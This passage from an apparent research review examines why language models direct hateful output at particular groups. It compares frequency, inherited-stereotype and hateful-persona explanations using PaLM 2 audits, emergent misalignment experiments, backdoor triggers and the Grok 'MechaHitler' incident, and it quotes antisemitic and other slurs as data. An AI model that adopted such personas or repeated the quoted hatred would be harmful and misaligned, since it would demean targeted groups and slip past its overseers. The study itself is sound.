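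The positivity of the training sentences had a correlation of 0.59 with the model's bias. The paper also lists the number of sentences for each of the 30 names. The correlation between these counts and the model's bias is close to zero, at about 0.05 with Americans, who have by far the most sentences, and about −0.06 without them.

| Name | Sentences in training text | Average positivity | Model's relative sentiment |
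|---|---|---|---|
| German | 593,000 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| Indian | 417,000 | 0.70 | +0.23 |
| Turk | 7,000 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Argentinian | 5,000 | 0.70 | +0.13 |

This is strong evidence that frequency does not determine how a model portrays a group. It is weaker evidence about which groups a model's output attacks, because the test supplied every name, so common groups were no more likely to come up than rare ones.

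Köksal and colleagues also suggest that models treat groups better when members of those groups write much of the training text. The English model was positive about Indians and Nigerians, and a German model was positive about Turks, the largest immigrant group in Germany. If this is right, a group can become more common in the training text and face less hostility, the opposite of what a simple frequency view predicts.

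### Common groups that models seldom choose

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) measures the share of words for different groups in two training collections. One is a 100-million-word collection for BabyLMs, small models that train on roughly as much language as a child encounters by age 13. The other is a reconstruction of BERT's training text from Wikipedia and books. The last column below compares the paper's figures with PaLM 2's ten most frequent targets.

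| Group | Share of BabyLM text | Share of BERT text | Among PaLM 2's ten most attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.07% | 1.83% | no |
| Women | 1.03% | 1.30% | yes |
| White people | 0.049% | 0.067% | no |
| Black people | 0.035% | 0.062% | yes |
| Asians | 0.014% | 0.034% | yes |
| Christians | 0.034% | 0.065% | no |
| Muslims | 0.007% | 0.028% | yes |
| Jews | 0.008% | 0.007% | yes |
| LGBTQ people | 0.017% | 0.022% | yes |

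Among the genders, the ethnic groups and the religions, the group mentioned most often is missing from PaLM 2's list. If attacks on the three religious groups depended only on how often BERT's training text mentions each one, Christians would receive 65% of them, Muslims 28% and Jews 7%. For Jews to receive as many attacks as Christians, mentions of Jews would have to be hostile about nine times as often as mentions of Christians.

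Google did not train PaLM 2 on either collection, and the proportions in its own data may differ. The share for Muslims is four times as large in one collection as in the other, so the order of the groups matters more than the exact ratios. Google's English text is still unlikely to mention Jews more often than Christians.

The frequency view can better explain the case of white people. Hansen and colleagues point to the "white default", the habit of mentioning a person's race mainly when that person is not white. Much text is therefore about white people without using the word "white", and a model trained on it may rarely name them either. The white default does not explain the cases of men or Christians, whom both collections name more often than women or Jews.

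The source of the text can matter too. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained BERT models of four sizes on web text, on Wikipedia or on both. The models then completed sentences about roughly 50 identity groups. The web text was more negative than Wikipedia about nearly every group, and the models trained on it gave more negative completions. Completions were most often unusually negative for the words "elderly", "deaf" and "Muslim". The paper does not report how often each group appeared, so its results show the effect of the kind of text rather than the number of mentions.

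Ali and colleagues then retrained the models to detect toxic comments and measured the false positive rate for each group, meaning the share of harmless sentences about that group that a model flagged as toxic. The rates for "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" were unusually high whichever text the model had first learned from, and using larger models did not remove the problem. They attribute this to the labelled examples used in retraining, though they did not count how often those examples paired each group with toxic language. The result suggests that later training can matter more than the counts in the original text, although wrongly flagging a sentence about gay people is different from attacking them.

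### Hospital notes and regional minorities

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested whether a model's associations point in the same direction as those in its training text. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT trained on hospital notes. Soetan added descriptions such as "black male" to 98 real sentences from the notes and compared the model's probabilities for certain words with its probabilities when the sentences described a white man. Soetan then checked whether the same words were more or less common in each group's notes.

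In seven of 12 comparisons involving words about cooperation, the difference between patient groups in the model's predictions ran in the opposite direction from the difference in the notes. The word "refused", for instance, appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 words in the notes of Black patients and 7.75 times in those of white patients, but the model assigned it a lower probability for Black patients. Across all word categories, the directions differed in 21 of 32 comparisons. Soetan concludes that the model itself produces most of the bias.

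The figures do not justify so strong a conclusion. Coin tosses would produce at least seven disagreements in 12 about 39% of the time, and at least 21 in 32 about 5.5% of the time. The results are consistent with the counts failing to predict the direction of the bias, which is a weaker finding than the model reversing them. The counts also seem very small. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, as would happen with a sample of about 2,100 words, so one extra occurrence of a word could change the direction of a comparison.

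A more basic problem is that Soetan identified each patient's race from the hospital's database. A model learns little about any link between race and refusing treatment from a note that records a refusal but does not mention race. The comparison may therefore have used counts that the model could not have learned. "Refused" is also hardly an insult, so the audit provides little evidence about hostility.

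Other medical work has found that a model's biases are hard to predict from its training text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on different collections of text varied, often unpredictably, in how readily they recommended opioids for different demographic groups.

Rarely mentioned minorities provide another test of this view. Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025), in *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, examined 23 models and 270 marginalised groups in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Arab countries. For the models that fill gaps in sentences, they compared pairs of sentences about a group, one toxic and one not, and counted how often the model gave the toxic one the higher score. Both sentences name the group, so a common name has little effect on the comparison.

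Several small groups ranked among the five with the highest scores in their region and category, including Yazidis in the Arab world, Nubians in Egypt, Druze in the United States, and Sorbs, a Slavic minority, in Germany. A model can therefore associate a group with toxic language even if most people seldom write about that group. But the same lists include Sunnis and Arabs in the Arab world, Catholics in the United States, and Christians in Britain. Christians therefore do not always score low when a test names them, though they may be uncommon targets when the target is left open.

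Elsafoury and Hartmann found low scores for some of the least-covered groups, such as the Muhamash, a marginalised group in the Arab world, and Ahmadis, whom Arabic news outlets rarely cover. They suggest that a model may have no associations with a group that is missing from its training text. This supports a modest role for frequency, since a model cannot learn to insult a group by name if the name never appears in its training text. However, they did not count mentions of any group, so their results cannot show how many mentions are enough for a model to learn this.

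### The reply that frequency makes groups available

Defenders of the frequency view can accept much of this and argue more narrowly that frequency determines which groups a model is likely to name as targets, while other features of the text determine how it describes them. Sorbs would then be absent from PaLM 2's main targets because the model seldom produces their name, even if it readily links them with toxic language when a prompt includes it.

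The narrower claim may also explain why Black people were frequent targets in the free-choice audits but drew few hateful statements from the retrained GPT-4o. Both results would make sense if the training text mentions Black people very often but a fairly small share of those mentions is hostile. Their prominence in the text Hansen and colleagues studied is consistent with this, although some uses of "black" there may refer to the colour.

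However, availability cannot explain why the retrained GPT-4o was far more hostile towards Jews than towards Black people, because the questions named each group. Nor does it explain why models that choose their own targets attack Jews and women more than Christians and men, who are at least as available. It can explain why obscure groups are unlikely targets, but it does little to explain why some familiar groups are targeted more than others.

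Defenders of the frequency view could instead count only hostile mentions. Chen and colleagues' results make this more plausible, since the models they tested tracked how often a group appeared near a disease. But a count of hostile mentions depends on what people write about a group as well as how often they write about it, so much of the frequency view's success would then come from the explanation it was meant to replace.

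The narrower claim still predicts that gaps due to frequency should shrink once prompts name every group. Testing it requires groups that are described with equal hostility in the training text but mentioned at very different rates. The audits of PaLM 2 and the retrained GPT-4o did not match groups in this way, and the auditors had no access to the counts needed to do so.

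## The view that inherited stereotypes decide

The main rival to the frequency view is that models produce hostile output about certain groups because people have repeated the same accusations against those groups for a very long time. On this view, once a group's name appears often enough in the training data for a model to learn it, the content of further mentions matters much more than their number.

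### Stock accusations

A group can be the usual target of a particular accusation even if it has a low stereotype density, meaning that only a small share of its mentions are hostile or stereotyped. Suppose a collection of text mentions group A 100,000 times and group B a million times, and 1,000 passages accuse one of the two groups of secretly controlling the banks. If 900 of those passages name A, the accusation appears in 0.9% of A's mentions and 0.01% of B's. A model trained on this collection will seldom bring up the accusation when writing about A. But if a text is already discussing who secretly controls the banks, the model is likely to name A, because 90% of the accusing passages do, even though B is mentioned ten times as often overall.

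This could explain why PaLM 2 so often attacked Jews in runs that began with another group. Repeated requests for more toxic text may push a run towards conspiracy theories, and most of those in the training text are about the same few groups.

Repetition matters as well as density. Suppose 4% of the mentions of each of two groups are hostile. For one group, the hostile text repeats four accusations, and each follows the group's name 1% of the time. For the other, it is spread over 400 accusations at 0.01% each. Many systems limit a model to a set number of the most likely next words, and Dutta and colleagues varied this number between 20 and 100 in PaLM 2. With a limit of 40, the four stock accusations would probably remain and nearly all of the 400 would be excluded, so the first group would receive much more hostility even though the density is the same for both.

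Antisemitism is the clearest case of such repetition. Medieval writers accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdering Christian children. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery first published in Russia in 1903, describes a Jewish plan to rule the world. Later authors copied, updated and refuted these stories, so a model's training data contains many versions of each, and the model can continue one from a short opening.

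One way to isolate old prejudice is to train a model on old text alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish writing from before 1918. When one of them continued 2,577 passages that named no group, 12.42% of its continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. The researchers then read some of these mentions to judge whether they carried prejudice. Breaking such judgements down by group would show which hostilities a model can learn without text from the internet.

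### Muslims and violence

The best-known early evidence comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), in which OpenAI's GPT-3 completed a neutral sentence about two Muslims entering an unnamed place. Of 100 completions, 66 contained words related to violence. When the sentence named another religious group instead, the rate was between 5% and 15%, according to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026). Every prompt named a group, so the gap cannot come from GPT-3 mentioning Muslims more often.

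The completions varied in weapon and setting, which suggests that GPT-3 was not simply copying a few headlines. In a separate test, where GPT-3 completed analogies about religious groups, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time and "Jewish" with "money" 5% of the time.

Abid and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of violent completions by first describing Muslims with a positive adjective. Across 50 adjectives, the rate of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%, and with the best six it fell to 20%. "Calm" had little effect, while "hard-working" and "luxurious" worked better because they changed the subject. GPT-3 may therefore have learned which topics usually accompany the word "Muslim" rather than a general judgement that Muslims are violent. A model could learn that link from news reports about terrorism, even if the reports never insulted Muslims.

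The 66% figure is probably too high an estimate of how often GPT-3 portrayed Muslims as attackers. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, checked violent completions by hand and found that in 27% of them the people in the prompt had not committed the violence. If the same proportion held in the earlier data, the figure would fall to about 48%, still far above the rate for any other religion.

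They repeated the test on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had retrained to be less toxic. Only five of 600 completions portrayed the people in the prompt as violent criminals, but all five were about Muslims. Violent completions became more common when they replaced the name of the religion with invented personal names. Across 480 completions, there were 18 violent ones for Muslim names, eight for Christian names and four for Hindu names.

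The kind of violence differed too. Armed robbery and domestic violence appeared with all three religions, but bombs and terrorism appeared only with Muslims. The extra violence was concentrated in bombs and terrorism, as one would expect if GPT-3 had learned a specific stereotype. A general bias against Muslims should have increased every kind of violence.

There is less evidence on newer models. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites research from 2025 that still finds a disproportionate association between Islam and violence. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, looked for the association inside five models, including versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They counted the features that responded both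 to words about a religion and to words about terrorism and crime.

Islam had the largest overlap with violence in all five models, between 9% and 22% above the average for five religions, but the differences were often small. In Llama 3.1, for example, Islam shared 12 features with the violent words, while Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism shared 11 each. When Simbeck and Mahran instead searched the texts that activated each religion's features for words about crime, Hinduism scored higher than Islam in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. Judaism's overlap with violence was close to average in every model, even though Jews were frequent targets in the audits. The stereotype view would predict this, since the traditional accusations against Jews concern money and secret power more than open violence.

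Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, designed a test of anti-Muslim bias for six newer models, using prompts that differ only in the religion named. They state that the numbers in their draft are placeholders, so the paper does not settle whether the bias persists. But newer models still show some stereotypes. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models for stereotyped links between words and ethnic names, and found some of the strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

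### The vocabulary of elicited hatred

Dutta and colleagues used the hostile text from their audit to build a word embedding, which places words used in similar contexts close together. The closest words to "Jews" included "greedy", "conniving", "scheming" and "parasitic". Those near "Muslims" included "terrorists", "fanatical" and "sharia". The words near "women" were about domestic work and supposed weakness, such as "cooking", "childrearing", "emotional" and "irrational". Those near "disabled" included "burden" and "euthanized".

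Many other religions had no such vocabulary. The closest words to "Christians", "Hindus" and "Sikhs" were mostly the names of other religious groups, and "nonviolence" was among the closest to "Jains". This supports the stereotype view, because the models had been asked for toxic text about these groups in the same way. Two of the published examples suggest that a model may leave gaps when it has no stock accusation to use. PaLM 2 left blanks where the insults should go in a text about Kemetists, who follow a modern revival of ancient Egyptian religion. Mistral left similar blanks in a text about the Mehri people of Yemen and Oman.

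Words close to a group's name are not always accusations against that group. For example, "Blacks" is close to "Jews" probably because the hostile texts often list the two groups together.

The text about Jews also contained "vermin", "rats", "subhuman" and "filth". Comparing people to vermin was prominent in Nazi propaganda against Jews and in the propaganda that preceded the genocide of Tutsis in Rwanda. PaLM 2 also used "Untermenschen", the Nazi term for people considered subhuman, which no other model in the audit produced. Dutta and colleagues ask whether PaLM 2 had been trained on more text sympathetic to Nazism or had a richer vocabulary because it was much larger.

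The second possibility is plausible, since a model can learn the language of Nazism from history books. When the researchers asked Mistral, Tulu and Alpaca to use the word in a sentence, all three correctly described how the Nazis had used it. The imagery is also not limited to Jews, as PaLM 2 called Democrats vermin when a run began with them. Vermin comparisons therefore show that the models learned a traditional way of dehumanising people, but they are weak evidence about what kind of source the models learned it from.

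### Invented people with Jewish names

Stereotypes can also appear when nobody asks for hostility. In *From Myth to Model* (*American Psychologist*, 2026), Gutman and Gilead studied how models describe invented people with Jewish names. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produce 126 Jewish and 126 non-Jewish American names, with one man and one woman in each group for every age from 18 to 80. The Jewish names included Ethan Katz and Noah Weiss, and the others included Tyler Johnson and Kyle White.

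In Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), the model chose a home, an occupation, values, and three good and three bad traits for each name, then wrote a biography of about 100 words. The researchers removed the names and every reference to religion before collecting ratings from GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and 378 people, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*. Any difference in the ratings therefore had to come from what the model had written about each person.

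The raters found the characters with Jewish names more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled, future-oriented, hierarchical and obsessive. They also rated these characters less likeable and less concerned with the community. The pattern also appeared with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral. The abstract and the university's account give the direction of these differences but not their size.

The study's main strength is that human and machine raters agreed, which shows that the difference was in the biographies and did not depend on a biased judge model. Some of the difference may come from occupations. In one published example, Zachary Oppenheimer is an ambitious financial analyst, while Curtis Stewart "brings history to life" and supports other people. An unprejudiced reader could rate the analyst as more privileged and less warm.

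The instructions may also have encouraged stereotypes. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, the model had to imagine itself as a novelist skilled at choosing names to suit characters' traits. This may have led it to exaggerate associations that would be weaker in other writing.

Gutman and Gilead then asked the models which fictional characters resembled the two profiles. The models matched the profile from the Jewish names to Sherlock Holmes, Walter White and Michael Corleone, and the other to Charlie Brown, Marge Simpson and Neville Longbottom, as Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*. The researchers then told the models that they were studying prejudice and asked which social groups people associate with the traits of the first set of characters. All three models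 named Jews. This answer is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased model with information about the history of antisemitism would give the same answer to a question about prejudice.

None of the biographies attacked anyone, but the study shows that a model can contain the material for an accusation of cold, calculating power even when its output is polite. The study cannot explain why Jews are targeted more than other groups, because it compared them only with non-Jewish Americans in general. Gutman suspects that the same method would reveal a similarly troubling portrait of many other groups.

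### Accusations of power and accusations of weakness

Gutman and Gilead's main ratings concern warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) defines warmth as the intentions people attribute to a group, and competence as the group's ability to act on them. People tend to envy a group that seems cold but competent and to pity one that seems warm but incompetent. According to *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), groups that seem to lack both qualities face contempt, harassment and neglect.

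This may explain why different stereotypes lead to different kinds of hostility. People who accuse a group of secret power blame it for everyone else's problems. Segregating the group would leave its supposed power in place, so the accusation easily leads to calls for expulsion or killing. A group accused of weakness seems inferior but not dangerous, so its accusers can propose keeping it in a lower position.

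Recent models reproduce the structure that the theory describes. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had six models rate 34 regional identities on warmth and competence. In all six, regions rated higher on warmth tended to be rated lower on competence, with correlations from −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4. The correlation was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4.

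The hostile text from the audit by Dutta and colleagues fits the theory less neatly.

| Group | Typical accusations | Typical demands | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | greed, scheming, control of the media and banks | expulsion or killing | good |
| Black people | inferiority, laziness, violence | segregation, loss of rights | good |
| Women | irrationality, fitness only for domestic work | staying at home, losing the vote | good |
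| Immigrants | crime, draining resources | deportation, a border wall | partial: removal without an accusation of power |
| Disabled people | being a burden | killing | poor |

Surveys usually find that people see disabled people as warm but less competent, so the theory predicts pity or neglect towards them. The models instead wrote that disabled people should be "euthanized". History explains this better. The Nazi regime murdered disabled people in a programme it called euthanasia, and justified the killing by calling them a burden. The models seem to have reproduced this specific historical argument, which does not follow from the general stereotype.

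A reputation for being competent but cold does not seem to be enough to attract the kind of hostility that Jews received. PaLM 2's first rewrites about European countries stood out for words such as "arrogant" and "stuckup", which suggest competence without warmth, but "exterminated" was a distinctive word only for countries in Africa and Asia. Surveys of Americans also tend to find that rich people are seen as competent but cold, yet rich people are not among PaLM 2's ten most frequent targets. The long written tradition of calls to expel or kill Jews may explain the difference. Bilewicz et al. (2026), introducing the issue of *American Psychologist* that contains Gutman and Gilead's study, similarly argue that antisemitism challenges standard models of stereotyping.

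The audit was also poorly suited to detecting pity, because each request asked for more toxic text than the last. Even a run that began with condescension was likely to end in calls for violence. PaLM 2 called for the extermination of Republicans too. The accusations are therefore better evidence of inherited stereotypes than the calls for violence that follow them.

### The risk of circular reasoning

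Researchers rarely measure stereotype density separately from a model's output. The word associations in the audit, for example, describe what the models wrote. If an analyst infers from them that the training text often calls Jews greedy, and then uses the training text to explain why the models did so, the explanation is circular. This kind of explanation would also fit almost any result. If the models had attacked Buddhists most, someone could have searched for old texts against Buddhists and cited them as the cause.

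To avoid this, researchers have to examine the training text itself, as Köksal and colleagues did for BERT and Ali and colleagues did for web text and Wikipedia.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used a measure called pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [ *p*(group and word) ÷ ( *p*(group) × *p*(word) ) ].

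If a group's name appears in 1% of passages and "greedy" in 0.1%, they would appear together by chance in 0.001%. If they appear together in 0.01%, the ratio inside the logarithm is 10. Doubling the number of passages about the group, without changing the proportion that contain "greedy", would leave the ratio almost unchanged. The measure therefore nearly separates density from frequency. Across several model families, bias correlated positively with this measure, calculated from each model's own training text.

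This makes it much harder to dismiss stereotype density as just another name for the pattern in the output. But the bias scores record only how often a model favours a stereotype on standard tests, not which groups it attacks under pressure. A direct test would measure the stereotype density for each group in a model's training text and compare it with the share of the model's hostile output aimed at that group.

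Density can differ widely between sources. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) examined posts about Judaism and Israel using 26 categories of antisemitism and found roughly ten times as much antisemitism on Telegram as on Facebook. Before the attacks of 7 October 2023, the antisemitic posts on Telegram mostly repeated old stereotypes about Jewish power and conspiracies. BERT's training text mentions Christians more often than Jews, and density would have to be nine times higher for Jews to offset this. The tenfold difference between platforms makes a gap of that size more plausible, although the German study did not compare groups.

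### Text that condemns the accusation

Much of the text that contains antisemitic accusations was written to document or condemn them. Histories of the Holocaust quote Nazi propaganda, and articles about conspiracy theories have to explain the theories. A search for the accusations would count all of this as stereotyped content.

Suppose 1,000 passages contain a stock accusation against group A, of which 700 condemn it and 300 endorse it. Another 400 passages contain one against group B, of which 50 condemn it and 350 endorse it. Counting every passage makes A look two and a half times as badly treated as B, even though slightly more passages endorse the accusation against B.

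Which count is better depends on what a model learns from a refutation. Training makes the quoted words more probable, but it also teaches the model that they tend to follow phrases such as "the propaganda claimed". The model will probably reproduce the criticism along with the accusation in ordinary use, but it may repeat the accusation alone when prompted to be toxic. Most of PaLM 2's violent rewrites lack disclaimers, which is consistent with this but does not show where the model learned the accusations.

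Software can separate endorsement from criticism to some extent. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) found that models did better when instructed to check for sarcasm and criticism and to consider whether a post promoted antisemitism.

Coded language causes the opposite error by making hostile text look milder than it is. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) found that hateful posts about Muslims received significantly higher toxicity scores than hateful posts about Jews. One post about a "zionist occupied government" scored only 0.30. Toxicity scores could therefore underestimate the density of antisemitism even where a keyword search overestimates it. A developer who removes only high-scoring passages from the training text may delete open insults but leave many coded conspiracy theories for the model to learn.

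## The view that the model adopts a hateful character with its own enemies

Prejudices tend to come in sets. Someone who writes that Jews secretly control the banks may well oppose immigration and admire Hitler too, while a man who posts abuse about feminists has different enemies. A model predicts such texts better if it can recognise what kind of person is writing. Some researchers therefore think that retraining or pressure towards bad behaviour leads a model to write as a familiar type of bad person would. The model's output may then attack the groups that such a person hates, even if nobody has named them.

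A character in this sense is a set of opinions and habits of speech that occur together in the training text. The view does not require the model to have convictions. If hostile output comes from several characters, a group's target share is the sum, over all characters, of

*w* × *t*,

where *w* is the share of hostile output written in that character and *t* is the share of the character's attacks that fall on the group. The figures below are invented.

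| Source of the hostile output | Jews | Immigrants | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi character only | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Anti-feminist troll only | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 80% Nazi, 20% troll | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| 20% Nazi, 80% troll | 22% | 20% | 58% |

A model could thus attack mostly Jews after one change and mostly women after another, even though its pretraining text stayed the same. Jews might recur as targets because Nazis are among the best-known examples of evil in English writing, so a model pushed towards evil in general often ends up writing like a Nazi.

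This view would also explain why the retrained GPT-4o in the AE Studio test produced both hatred of Jews and fantasies of an all-white world. Counts of words about Jews and white people do not connect the two, but a Nazi holds both opinions. Other answers wished for the end of white people, which no Nazi would write, so a single character cannot explain the whole result.

### From insecure code to praise of Nazis

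Much of the evidence for this view comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples that contained no opinions about people, yet some of its answers to unrelated questions then praised Nazi ideology. In the introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, Qureshi (2026) mentions a model that put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party.

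Control experiments suggest that the apparent motive behind the code, sabotage or help, matters more than the code itself. GPT-4o did not become similarly misaligned when the researchers retrained it on secure code, or on the same insecure answers with prompts in which the user openly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching.

Evans explains this in terms of probability. An assistant that secretly sabotages Python code but is kind and honest in everything else would have a very strange personality, and the pretraining text contains few people like that. A generally malicious assistant is more plausible. If the odds before retraining are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the broadly malicious assistant over the narrow saboteur, thousands of examples of insecure code leave those odds unchanged, because both would write it. The examples do make a helpful assistant very unlikely. Evans says the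 team does not have a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours without generalising them.

The character does not seem to depend on safety tuning. Betley and colleagues also retrained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained, using insecure code. It answered every question with code, so they embedded their questions in the code of a web application. The model then often gave misaligned answers, but a matching model retrained on secure code did not.

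Training a model on number sequences can be enough to misalign it. In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed the instruction from the resulting data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o showed misalignment after retraining on this data, especially when the test questions were formatted like the training data.

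These experiments provide little evidence about which groups a misaligned model attacks. The eight main test questions cover topics such as boredom, quick money and ruling the world, and only one, on gender roles, directly concerns a group that an audit of hateful output would list. The model's praise of Nazis suggests which groups it would target, but Betley and colleagues did not count how often it attacked each group.

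### Features for toxic and sarcastic characters

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the character inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after retraining on faulty code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that Simbeck and Mahran used to look for religious stereotypes, to divide this activity into 2.1 million features. For each feature, they calculated

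change = average activity after retraining − average activity before,

using 44 test questions. They then took the 1,000 features that had risen most and tested whether each one affected behaviour. To do this, they altered the activity in one layer of the model while it was writing:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction of the feature.

A positive strength turns the feature up, and a negative strength turns it down. Changing a feature that accompanies bad behaviour without causing it should make little difference. The researchers selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%.

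The researchers called the most powerful feature the toxic persona feature. In samples of pretraining text, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. It is also strongly active on attempts to get round a model's safeguards by giving the model a role to play. When the researchers turned the feature up in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Turning it down in the retrained models suppressed their misalignment. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the behaviour.

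The feature's activity also increased substantially before the behaviour appeared, when only 5% of the retraining examples were bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment. After training that rewarded bad answers, some reasoning models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the intermediate steps they write out before answering.

Reversing the change took about 120 examples of secure code. Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if retraining switches the model between characters it already knows than if it teaches the model new hatreds one by one. But the recovery may be incomplete. Evans describes later work in which models looked almost entirely aligned after corrective training, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. One model, trained on a mixture of normal recipes and poisonous seafood recipes, behaved well until a question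 mentioned the sea. An audit could likewise miss a hateful character if none of its questions triggered it.

The words most closely tied to the toxic persona feature include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", but none of those listed names an ethnic or religious group, so the feature does not obviously represent a Nazi. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Turning up the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while turning up one of the sarcasm features did increase errors. Wang and colleagues' experiments make a strong case that character-like features control misalignment in GPT-4o. However, they do not report whom the model attacked when they turned up each feature, so the idea that a villainous character brings its own enemies remains an inference.

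### Ninety harmless facts about Hitler

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that comes closer to making that step. Evans and colleagues retrained a GPT model on 90 answers that Hitler might have given to questions about harmless personal matters, such as favourite music or soup. None of the answers mentioned Hitler or politics. According to Qureshi's interview, the model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler, correctly named Hitler's mother, and expressed Hitler's political attitudes, including a wish to reclaim territory for Germany.

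Many people like Wagner, so that answer alone is almost no evidence that the speaker is Hitler. Many such answers together can identify him, even though a safety filter that examines one example at a time would find nothing to remove. Suppose the starting odds that the speaker is Hitler are one in a billion, and each answer is twice as likely to come from Hitler as from anyone else. If the answers are independent, 30 of them raise the odds to about even, and 40 raise them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

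Fame is apparently not essential, since Evans reports a similar effect with US presidents, including the earliest ones. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) includes the 90 examples in a collection of retraining data and lists a fixed answer format as the trigger needed to test the resulting model, so someone chatting with it normally might never see the character.

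This is the best evidence that a model can acquire political hostility as part of an identity, because the retraining data contained no politics. But it is a special case, because Hitler is a real person whose hatreds are well documented, and the 90 facts point to him. Insecure code could come from a thief, a bored teenager or a spy, each with different enemies or none. In the interview, Evans similarly describes many ways for a model to be evil, from Nazi sympathies to complete indifference towards people. The interview also describes the model's territorial ambitions but gives no count of the groups it attacked.

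### Grok in July 2025

Grok provides a case from outside the laboratory. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed the chatbot's public instructions to welcome politically incorrect claims and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to PolitiFact (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July, Grok linked surnames that are often Jewish to anti-white activism, recommended Hitler to deal with the supposed problem, and adopted the name "MechaHitler". A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), said that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

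The instructions quoted in press reports gave Grok general permission to offend but do not mention Jews. A model that had only become blunter might have insulted everyone. If Grok had taken on the character of a far-right internet troll, that would explain why it directed its hatred at Jews and treated Hitler as a hero.

xAI instead blamed restored instructions that had led Grok to follow the tone of users' posts. According to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, they told the chatbot to reply as a human would and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Musk wrote that Grok had been too eager to please its users. On this account, the enemies came from the people posting. One widely reported exchange began with a troll account that used the name Steinberg, and Hitler came up after a user asked which 20th-century figure should deal with the problem, a question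 that practically invites the answer.

The timing slightly favours xAI's account. Engadget dates the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, hours before the posts, whereas the public instructions had changed days earlier. But the restored instructions also encouraged offence, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Testing both sets of instructions on neutral posts would help, because a chatbot with a hateful character could give hostile replies to them, while one that copies its users would not.

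An earlier incident shows that instructions can make a model repeat a theme across unrelated topics without it taking on a troll's personality. In May 2025, Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and taxes. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's instructions to require a specific response on a political topic.

### Characters that researchers assigned

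Researchers have also studied the question by telling a model which character to play. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT 90 characters and asked it about 123 subjects, including races, religions and countries. Software scored each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest of five scores for each combination. These scores averaged 0.11 with no character, 0.62 for "a bad person" and 0.40 for a set of dictators.

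According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT targeted some groups three times as much as others whichever character it played. This would be a serious problem for the character view, which predicts that the targets change with the character. The race scores range from 0.10 for Africans to 0.29 for Northern Europeans, which matches the threefold gap, but the paper does not report them separately for each character. An average over 90 characters could show this gap even if the Nazi and the anti-feminist ranked the groups in opposite orders.

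The paper breaks down its results for only one type of character, dictators, and this breakdown supports the view more. When ChatGPT played dictators, its answers about former colonial powers were significantly more toxic than those about other countries. Those powers are plausible enemies for a character such as Mao Zedong. However, the paper does not report whether ChatGPT was equally harsh about them when it played athletes or journalists.

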